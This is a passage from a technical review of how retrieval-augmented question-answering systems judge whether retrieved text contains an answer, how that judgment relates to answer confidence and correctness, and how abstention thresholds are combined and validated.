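| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 28% | 96% | 29% | 96% |

With the old threshold, the SQuAD direction classified nearly every MuSiQue question as unanswerable. A new threshold fixed most of this, so the ranking had carried over even though the old threshold hadn't. In the last row, however, the new threshold hardly changed the result. The high scores on RepLiQA are encouraging because its documents are invented, which limits how much the models' own knowledge could have helped.

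It's less clear that the direction represents a judgment about the passage. Adding enough of it made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. It may partly represent readiness to write "unanswerable", which is the criterion Lavi and colleagues used to select it. When they compared the direction with prompts, they used labels to fit a threshold for the direction but not for the prompts. They didn't test whether the token probability of "unanswerable" would do as well with its own fitted threshold.

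They reviewed 100 of the direction's errors by hand, 50 from SQuAD 2.0 and 50 from Natural Questions. Only 53 were clear failures of the direction. In 26, the dataset's label was wrong, and most of the remaining 21 involved unclear questions or passages. For example, Natural Questions labels the question of where the ileum is in the body as unanswerable from a passage that describes it as the third and final part of the small intestine.

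The 26% is a share of the reviewed errors, not of all labels. On Natural Questions, 18 of the 50 reviewed errors came from wrong labels. The direction matched the dataset's labels about 80% of the time there, so if the sample is typical, correcting the wrong labels among its errors would raise its accuracy to about 87%. That estimate is probably too high, because nobody checked the labels on pairs where the direction agreed with the dataset, and any wrong labels among those would lower its accuracy.

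### A newer test with more models

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each question came with five documents that contained one answer, no answer, or two conflicting answers. They replaced real names with invented ones so the models could not answer from memory. A linear probe on the activations just before the reply identified which of the three cases applied 69% to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When prompted to report missing or conflicting evidence, most models did little better than guessing.

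The probes may have detected poor relevance in some cases. The documents in the no-answer sets all came from other questions, and Chen and colleagues found that word overlap alone can almost perfectly detect an unrelated question. A classifier based on the words in the question and documents scored only 35.6%, but this doesn't rule out a shortcut based on word overlap, because it can't easily measure whether the question and documents share words.

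A capable model doesn't always need a probe. When prompted, gpt-oss-20b, the only model in the study that reasoned before replying, caught an average of 94% of the texts without an answer, and the probe caught 93%. OLMo-3.1-32B caught 97% when prompted, but it gave the right response to only 41% of the texts that contained one answer. The probe for that model caught 93% of the texts without an answer and was right on 86% of those with one answer.

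### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

Wagner measured how separate an answer's correctness is from the question's answerability on the same items. He gave five models (2 to 14 billion parameters) questions from SelfAware, which mixes factual questions with ones that have no settled answer, such as philosophical questions. The models had no retrieved text, so "unanswerable" here means that the question has no definite answer, not that a passage lacks one.

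He sorted each model's results into correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions. Answer confidence, based on token probabilities, separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. A probe on the model's activations before the answer separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

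On Gemma 2 2B, average confidence in standardized units was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. The model's confidence was therefore no lower when a question had no answer than when it got an answerable question wrong.

The probe's labels put right and wrong answers to answerable questions in the same class, which might have caused this pattern. Wagner tested this by training the probe without any wrong answers to answerable questions. The probe still separated those wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

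The high scores on SelfAware are weaker evidence than they seem, though. A classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.87, because philosophical questions are worded differently from factual ones. Wagner therefore repeated the test, again without retrieved text, on CREPE, whose questions all come from one Reddit forum. He also used CREPE in his experiment on challenging false assumptions.

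| Signal | SelfAware: is the question answerable? | CREPE: are its assumptions sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the assumptions are sound | not tested | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |

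The activations were still the best signal on CREPE, but they were far from reliable. Answer confidence was nearly useless, though asking the models directly helped for most of them. Lavi and colleagues' directions, which came from questions with passages, also did worse on CREPE, with F1 scores of 59% to 62% after a new threshold was set.

In one test, Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real countries and countries with made-up names, and the model's confidence in its answers did separate the two, with an AUROC of 0.90. The model had no familiar answer for a made-up country, so its confidence fell. Retrieved text may remove this difference. The events in Chen and colleagues' invented news stories were just as unfamiliar, but the passages supplied plausible names and dates, and answer-based scores were close to chance.

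Wagner tested small models and doesn't claim that the pattern holds for much larger ones. His results are good evidence that correctness and answerability should be measured separately, but they don't show how large the gap would be for a current model reading retrieved passages.

### Recognising a problem without acting on it

A model that can detect a gap when asked may still not mention it in an ordinary answer. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models answered the questions in one test and said whether each was ambiguous in another. The table shows results for four of the models with retrieved passages.

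| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Clarifying question asked when answering an ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 48% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 36% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 39% | 1.0% |

No model asked for clarification on more than 5% of ambiguous questions when given no passages, and adding passages usually lowered the rate further. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it.

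The second column of figures weakens the first half of that conclusion. A model that calls nearly half the clear questions ambiguous will catch many ambiguous ones even if it can barely tell the two apart. The average of each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones ranges from 51% to 62% without passages and from 51% to 67% with them, while guessing would get 50%. The models could recognise ambiguity better than their answers showed, but not by nearly as much as the gap between 75% and 0.3% suggests. Ambiguity is also a different problem from a missing answer, since a passage can completely answer one reading of a question.

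*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention in 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, using 20 datasets. These include SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and a set of questions about scientific papers, all three of which supply a text. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models given extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even though the training made them more accurate on answerable questions.

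When Kirichenko and colleagues also assessed the written reasoning, they found more expressions of doubt, but the final answers were still definite. A system that checks only the final answer would miss this doubt. Checking the reasoning is not a simple fix, because it also contains doubts about questions that do have answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without many more mistaken abstentions.

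Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a similar gap in five open reasoning models given mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. The researchers prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. In the main test, the models did so on 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems, although by the end of the reasoning, probes could usually distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy.

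Liu and colleagues also stopped the models partway through and asked why the problem was unanswerable. Many of the explanations were correct, but this is weaker evidence than the probes because the question revealed that something was wrong. To increase abstention, the researchers monitored the model's activations and encouraged it to abstain when the activations indicated an unsolvable problem. This raised abstention to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than three percentage points.

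Telling a model to abstain when the retrieved text lacks the answer doesn't reliably stop it from answering. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient text. Phi-4 had the lowest rate, but it also refused 18.3% of the questions with sufficient text.

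### For and against a separate question

Asking separately whether the text contains an answer is most useful when passages are close to the topic and the answering model is fluent. The model can then draw on a related passage that lacks the answer to write a confident response, and few models will point out the gap unprompted. A separate question also produces a score that the system's owner can calibrate against labels for whether the text contains the answer, regardless of whether the final answer is correct.

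But asking separately whether the passages are sufficient works only with a capable model. When Chen and colleagues asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.540, compared with Luna's 0.784. Weak models may also report problems everywhere, as many of Su and Cardie's models did, and as Wagner's did when he told them to challenge false assumptions. An owner who can read the model's activations may do better with a probe, but would have to gather labels and check the threshold on each new collection.

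A single prompt that asks for an answer or "unanswerable" is cheaper than using a separate judge, and gpt-oss-20b's results suggest that it can be enough for some models. But the model has to decide whether to abstain while also trying to answer. The owner can test whether the single prompt is enough by comparing, on labelled pairs, how often it and the separate judge identify texts that lack the answer when both mistakenly refuse at the same rate.

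Answer confidence is still worth recording because it can help identify mistakes that the answerability score can miss. In Wagner's results, neither score could replace the other, so his abstention rule sets a threshold for each.

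## What the judgment says about whether the final answer is correct

Even a perfectly calibrated answerability score isn't the chance that the final answer is right. That chance is a sum over texts that contain an answer and texts that don't:

```
P(right) = P(text contains answer) × P(right, given that it does)
         + P(text lacks answer)    × P(right, given that it doesn't)
```

As a made-up example, suppose a system is right 90% of the time when the text contains an answer and 45% of the time when it doesn't.

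| Answerability score | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

Answers with a score of 0.1 are right almost half the time, and answers with a score of 1 are wrong one time in ten.

An owner who knows both rates can convert the answerability score into the probability that the final answer is correct, but the conversion is different for every collection. If the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, the rates above require a score of about 0.78. On company documents, where the model might be right only 10% of the time without the evidence, the score would have to be 0.875. If the model is right only 75% of the time even when the text contains the answer, no score is high enough. The conversion also assumes that both rates are the same at every score, which is probably false because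 a text that states its answer plainly should be easier both to judge and to answer from.

Even a judge that is always right about whether the text contains an answer would also be limited in how well its score separates right final answers from wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 questions come with texts that contain an answer, then at the rates above the system gets 450 of those 500 right, and 225 of the other 500. The judge's AUROC is 1 for whether the text contains an answer but only 0.76 for whether the final answer is right.

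### Wrong answers with the evidence, right answers without it

The retrieved text may be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) creates this case by replacing the correct answer in a supporting passage with a plausible wrong one. Models should abstain in that experiment, but prompting small models to do so fails. An answerability judge would not help, because a text with a false answer still counts as sufficient.

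The model may also misread a text that is true. Joren and colleagues examined wrong answers from sufficient texts and found that some models had failed to combine facts from several passages or to do the arithmetic. In other cases, the text disagreed with the benchmark's reference answer, so the "wrong" answer may have been a faithful reading. They often couldn't tell which had happened.

Right answers from insufficient texts have more varied causes. A guess has an even chance of being right when the question is yes/no or asks which of two bands has more members. Sometimes the text contains some of the facts needed and the model supplies the rest from its training. For example, one question asked which role an actress from a certain film had played in a sitcom. The text listed the film's actresses, but the model had to supply the role. A model can also correctly guess the intended meaning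 of an ambiguous question. In other cases, the judge or the grader made a mistake.

Joren and colleagues still found correct answers of this kind after removing the questions that models could answer without any text, so a closed-book test doesn't measure the second rate in the sum.

### How large the two rates are

In Joren and colleagues' 2024 tests, the best models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. The questions came from FreshQA, HotpotQA and a version of MuSiQue. A Gemini judge labeled the texts, so some of those labeled insufficient will have been sufficient.

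Supplying text also made the models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without text and 18.6% with it. Claude's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%.

The newest comparable figures are for questions about long PDF documents. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by giving them images of document pages and 1,452 questions that people had written about charts, tables and mixed layouts. Annotators had marked the pages that support each answer. The table gives accuracy for five of the models, counting a partly correct answer as half.

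| Model | Question only | Three retrieved pages | Annotated supporting pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 74.9% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 72.5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 59.4% | 74.0% |

Even with exactly the right pages, the best model scored 18 points below perfect. Much of that gap comes from misreading, since adding hand-made transcriptions of the tables to the same pages raised accuracy on table questions by 13 to 14 points. Plain text is easier to read than a scanned financial table, so the first rate should be higher in an ordinary text system.

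GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models were less accurate with retrieved pages than with the annotated pages, by 1.9 to 4.2 points when the search had found all the annotated pages and by 35 to 39 points when it had missed one. If the questions with a missing page were otherwise typical, accuracy on them was in the low or middle forties, about twice the models' accuracy from the question alone. This comparison is rough, because questions that need several pages are probably harder, and Sourati and colleagues don't claim that every annotated page is necessary.

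An incomplete text can be much better than none, but an irrelevant one can be worse than none. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on simple factual questions. Of the answers the model gave, 41% were right with no text, 17% with ten irrelevant passages, and 86% with one supporting passage among nine irrelevant ones. With ten irrelevant passages, the model also refused to answer 36% of the questions, including many it had answered correctly with no text.

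The second rate in the sum therefore depends on what the search step returns when it fails. Passages that supply half of the reasoning chain can raise the rate above the model's closed-book accuracy, while passages that only distract the model lower it below that level. The system's owner has to measure the rate on that system's own failed searches.

### What retrieved text does to confidence in the answer

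Tests on small open models suggest that the model's confidence in its answer doesn't reflect all this. If it did, an owner could use that confidence and ignore the sum.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question and asked for an answer and a stated confidence. Averaged over four datasets, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 across models and search methods. A model that claims 85% confidence and is right 45% of the time has an ECE of 0.4. ECE was lower on the yes/no questions in StrategyQA (0.17 to 0.27) and reached 0.76 on the two-step questions in Bamboogle. Average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68, so the stated confidence was also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

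Small models are overconfident even without passages, so these results don't show that the passages caused the problem. The study's controlled experiment is better evidence. It started with one supporting passage and added two others, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be contradictory, relevant but unhelpful, or irrelevant. Because the supporting passage was always there, a missing answer can't explain any of the change.

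Contradictory passages hurt calibration most, raising ECE by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for a reasoning model built on Llama. (These figures probably mean 0.32 and 0.35 on the ECE scale, since the paper uses percentages that way for its headline gains.) The models picked one side, and their average confidence hardly changed. Unhelpful passages had a smaller effect on ECE but raised average confidence, even when they were irrelevant to the question, apparently because more text made the models surer regardless of its content. Irrelevant passages also lowered AUROC by 8.6% and 15.7%.

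Consistent with this, the earlier paper *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) found that adding a retrieved document made a version of Llama 3.1 8B more accurate on Natural Questions but also increased its ECE, as its confidence rose more than its accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They gave Llama English questions and Qwen Chinese ones, sampled 16 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5, and compared several confidence scores. The table gives Brier scores for two of these confidence scores, excluding questions the model refused to answer.

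| Text supplied | Llama, vote share | Llama, stated | Qwen, vote share | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| 10 irrelevant passages | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 1 supporting, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that one supporting passage makes the models extremely well calibrated. If anything, the models become underconfident, except on questions whose answers they didn't know beforehand. When given only irrelevant passages, they are strongly overconfident.

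The studies agree about that last case and about the harm irrelevant text does. They disagree less than they seem to about supporting passages, because they make different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compare a supporting passage surrounded by noise with the same passage alone, while Zhou and colleagues compare it with no text. A supporting passage mixed with noise can lead to worse calibration than the passage alone but still far better calibration than no text.

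The kind of confidence also matters. Zhou and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on vote share, and their stated scores for Llama vary without an obvious pattern. Zhou and colleagues' questions need only one document, whereas three of Liu and colleagues' four datasets were built around questions that combine several facts. Zhou and colleagues' irrelevant passages also don't contradict the supporting one. Part of the improvement in the Brier score comes from higher accuracy. When 86% of answers are right, a constant confidence of 0.86 gets a Brier score of 0.12, about the same as Qwen's stated confidence. Qwen's vote share did better than that constant, so it carried some information about which answers were right.

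An owner may be able to use vote share on simple questions when the search has succeeded, but can't rely on a small model's stated confidence to drop when the search has failed or the passages disagree. Neither study tested a large current model.

### Training a model to allow for bad passages

Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. They wanted models to follow three rules. When passages conflict, the model should rely on its own knowledge. When some are irrelevant, they should not affect its answer or confidence. When none helps, the model should again rely on its own knowledge.

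The researchers took questions from HotpotQA and built sets of passages that were contradictory, consistent or useless. The model being trained wrote several responses to each, judging every passage and then the whole set before giving an answer and a confidence. For training, they kept the responses that judged the passages correctly, applied the rules, and had the lowest Brier score. About 2,000 examples were enough. The averages below cover the four models and four datasets.

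| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Prompt that states the rules | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| Full training, with judgments of the passages | 0.296 | 0.73 |

Putting the rules in the prompt gave about half the improvement in ECE but made the ranking slightly worse, so it mostly just lowered the confidence scores. Training on answers and confidence alone gave no improvement on average. The gain therefore seems to depend on having the model assess the passages first, which gives some support for asking about answerability. But an ECE of 0.3 is still far too high for using a fixed confidence threshold.

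Two of the three rules also have the model answer from memory when the text doesn't help. This is fine for someone who only wants a right answer, but it makes the resulting confidence useless for deciding whether a document supports what the system wrote.

### Combining answerability with confidence

The simplest combination is a veto, where the system doesn't answer if the answerability score is low. Chen and colleagues used their RINSE score as a veto on the twelve open models they had told to reply "unanswerable" when the evidence was missing. On average, the share of texts that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1% for insufficient texts and from 86.1% to 78.3% for sufficient ones. The veto still removed about 9% of the wanted answers, but it was better than refusing at random because it removed about 20% of the unwanted ones.

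Joren and colleagues rejected a veto for a different reason. It would discard the 35% to 62% of answers that were right even though the text was insufficient. Instead, they used the judge's verdict as one input to a prediction.

Their method first measures the model's confidence in its answer. For open models, they used P(True), sampling 20 answers to each question and asking the model five times whether an answer was correct. That would have been expensive with commercial models, so they asked those for their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the more probable one. FLAMe, the smaller of their judges, labelled the text sufficient or insufficient. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the confidence and the label whether the answer is wrong. The system abstains when the predicted risk of error is above a threshold. Changing the threshold trades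 the number of questions answered against the accuracy of the answers.

With invented weights, the prediction might look like this, where c is the model's confidence and s is 1 for a sufficient text and 0 otherwise:

```
P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2 + 3c + 1.2s))

c = 0.80, sufficient text      0.83
c = 0.50, sufficient text      0.67
c = 0.95, insufficient text    0.70
c = 0.80, insufficient text    0.60
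```

With a threshold of 0.65, the system would answer the first three and decline the last. It can still answer when the text is insufficient, but the model's confidence must be higher than when the text is sufficient.

Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on the questions answered by 2% to 10%, compared with a threshold on confidence alone. The gain was above 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only its safest questions, and above 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of them. There was no gain on MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time and the fitted weight on the label was zero.

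The label helps, though not everywhere, and the best figures come from particular points on the curve. It might help more with a better judge than FLAMe, but less with a newer model whose confidence scores are better. The experiment doesn't seem to have been repeated with 2026 models.

Joren and colleagues also tried fine-tuning small models to say "I don't know", but this had the opposite effect. With retrieved text, the original Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 53.6% of MuSiQue questions, answered 26.8% incorrectly and answered 19.6% correctly. After fine-tuning on data in which a fifth of the examples paired insufficient texts with the answer "I don't know", it abstained on 38.8%, answered 36.2% incorrectly and answered 25.0% correctly.

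Zhou and colleagues combined two different signals, the model's uncertainty without any text and how much that uncertainty changes when the text is added. If the model is sure without the text, or the text makes it much surer, the system treats the answer as known. Otherwise, it applies a threshold for refusing. They tested the rule with ten irrelevant passages per question, the case in which models refuse too much. For a model with no refusal training, refusals of questions it could have answered fell from 77% under a single threshold to 28%. The share of responses that were right answers or proper refusals rose from 44% to 52%. Since no text in that test contained an answer, we can't tell how the rule would behave on a normal mix of passages with and without answers.

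### Two thresholds

A fitted combination like Joren and colleagues' lets high confidence compensate for missing evidence. Wagner's rule prevents this because the system answers only if the answerability score and the answer confidence each exceed their own threshold. In the invented example, an answer with 0.95 confidence and an insufficient text would fail this rule.

He lets the system answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the questions it would get wrong. He sets the thresholds on one part of the data, checks on a second part that both limits hold with 90% confidence, and reports results on a third. The questions came from SelfAware and had no retrieved text, so "unanswerable" again means a question has no definite answer.

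| Rule, Llama 3.1 8B | Right answers kept | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | 0.31 | 5 |
| Threshold on answerability | 0.44 | 7 |
| Threshold on each | 0.75 | 12 |
| Fitted combination of the two | 0.81 | 13 |

All four rules passed the check. Using both signals looks much better than using either alone, because confidence barely separates unanswerable questions from ones the model gets wrong. A threshold strict enough to exclude the unanswerable questions therefore also removes most of the right answers.

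But the counts in the last column are small. The 95% interval for 12 out of 16 runs from about 48% to 93%, and for 5 out of 16 from 11% to 59%. The fitted combination beat the two thresholds by a single answer. Across Wagner's five models, the two-threshold rule passed the check on only two, the 8B and 14B models, while a plain confidence threshold passed on three but kept few right answers on each. A limit that lets through half of the wrong answers is also very loose, and Wagner couldn't tighten it because each check had only 18 to 22 wrong answers.

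The main advantage of two thresholds is therefore what the owner can do with them, more than how many right answers they keep. The owner can set one limit on answers without evidence and another on wrong answers, and can see which one a question failed. A low answerability score is a reason to search again, while low confidence with a sufficient text is a reason to try a stronger model or ask a person. Unlike a fitted combination, the two-threshold rule also enforces traceability when every answer has to be traceable to a document.

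### Predicting the outcome directly

Another approach trains a model to predict the total of the sum directly, without computing its separate parts. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to score how useful a passage is to a particular answering model. To make the training data, they gave the answering model one passage at a time and scored each passage as the average of two numbers: 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the passage supported that answer. For a new question, the small model scores all five retrieved passages, and the system uses the highest score as its confidence.

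The table compares this with P(True) by AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. P(True) had the advantage of 20 worked examples and ten sampled answers per question.

| Answering model and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | PopQA | RefuNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, P(True) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, passage utility | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
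| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passage utility | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The utility model's advantage is largest on RefuNQ, whose unanswerable questions concern things that don't exist. A model that has invented an answer about a fictional person tends to say the answer is correct when asked, whereas the utility model rates only whether the passages help, and none do. Across the datasets, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy rose from 65% to 74% when it answered only the 80% of questions with the highest utility.

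Taking the highest single score suits questions that one passage can answer. It would fail on the two bridge passages, which answer the question only when combined. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata expect that such questions may need another way of combining the scores. They also trained a separate utility model for each answering model and dataset, so a company that switches answering models has to train a new utility model.

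Jang and colleagues predict whether a person who relies on the system's response will make the right decision, which is a slightly later outcome than whether the response is correct. They had a language model play the user and make ten decisions based on each document's guidance, then trained a predictor to estimate the share that were right. The predictor's only inputs are the query and the document, so it can rank 20 documents before the system writes a response.

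It is also possible to train the answering model to state better numbers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model that states confidence p with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

```
q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²
```

This is highest when p equals q, so it favours honest probabilities for the same reason the Brier score does. It is also higher for answers that are more likely to be right. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a confidence of 35.8% would get a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had learned more than simply to report lower confidence. The share of errors made with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

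That is a much larger improvement than Liu and colleagues achieved, but on an easier problem. Guo and colleagues' model rated its own answers and started searching when its confidence was low, so there were no misleading passages to inflate its confidence scores. The result doesn't show whether the scores would stay calibrated after the model retrieves passages.

Passage-utility models, decision predictors and trained confidence are all fitted to whether the final answer is correct. Their scores therefore also reward correct answers that the model remembered rather than found in the retrieved text, and they can't show why a score is low.

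### Validating a threshold

Published accuracy figures can't tell an owner how often the system will be wrong on its own documents. A modest test can. Suppose the system's true error rate on the answers it accepts were 5%. The chance of seeing no errors in n accepted answers would be 0.95 multiplied by itself n times:

```
0.95^58 = 0.051
0.95^59 = 0.048
```

If someone checks 59 accepted answers and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. A rate of 5% or more would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. A larger test can support the same claim even with a few errors.

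| Claim, at 95% confidence | Answers needed with no errors | With 1 error | With 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Only accepted answers count toward the test, so if the threshold accepts 40% of questions, the owner needs about 150 questions to get 59 accepted answers. The owner also has to fix the size of the test beforehand, because someone who keeps adding cases will eventually reach a point where the results happen to look good, and can stop there.

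The owner first has to decide whether an error means that the final answer is wrong or that the retrieved text lacks the answer. A reviewer with the text open can record both.

The guarantee holds only if the threshold was chosen using data other than the 59 test cases. An owner who tries ten thresholds on those cases and picks one with no errors loses the guarantee. If ten thresholds were tested separately and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 40% of the time.

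Even a properly run test can mislead, and a count of zero errors is less reassuring than it looks. In one of Wagner's checks on questions with false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B's gate let through none of 77 flawed questions, which puts the rate below 3.8% at 95% confidence. On the next set it let through 7 of 91, or 7.7%, which is above that limit. Wagner also repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each model. The resulting claims failed on new questions in no more than 3.8% of cases, within the 5% that a 95% guarantee allows.

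A threshold can reject right answers as well as wrong ones, and the error rate among accepted answers doesn't measure how many of each it rejected. The owner can measure this by having the system answer the rejected questions too, without showing those answers to users. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with models answering from memory. Their prompt told GPT-5 mini that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They then made the model guess on the questions where it had abstained. Counting those guesses, it had abstained on 64% of the questions it got wrong and answered 81% of those it got right. A threshold on its stated confidence, set to accept the same number of answers, did slightly better.

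All of this assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose accepted answers are right 98% of the time when the text contains the answer and 50% when it doesn't, and 96% of the accepted texts contain it. Using the sum from the start of the section, the error rate is 3.9%. If a change to the document collection lowers that 96% to 80%, the error rate rises to 11.6%, even with the same model, judge and threshold.

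The search step often changes, and a new search method or a new way of splitting documents is a reason to repeat the test. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), from researchers at Fraunhofer and Volkswagen, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases, to keep only passages likely to come from the right source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets. But the statistical guarantee doesn't hold in general, because it requires new cases to be interchangeable with old ones, and whether they are depends on how the retriever is set up.

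Fifty-nine questions about the same three documents aren't 59 independent cases, because one badly scanned table can spoil many answers at once. For this kind of data, Sourati and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole documents. An owner should spread the test questions over as many documents as possible.

Systems that search several times need particular care, because each round changes both the answer and the confidence. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) describes a test that fits a calibration correction on separate data, freezes it, and replays the same saved searches and draft answers with raw and then corrected confidence. Any difference in the decisions must therefore come from the correction. The paper recommends estimating separately whether the current answer is right and how much another search would help. If the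 missing fact isn't in the collection, another search won't help, even when the system is only 60% sure of its answer.
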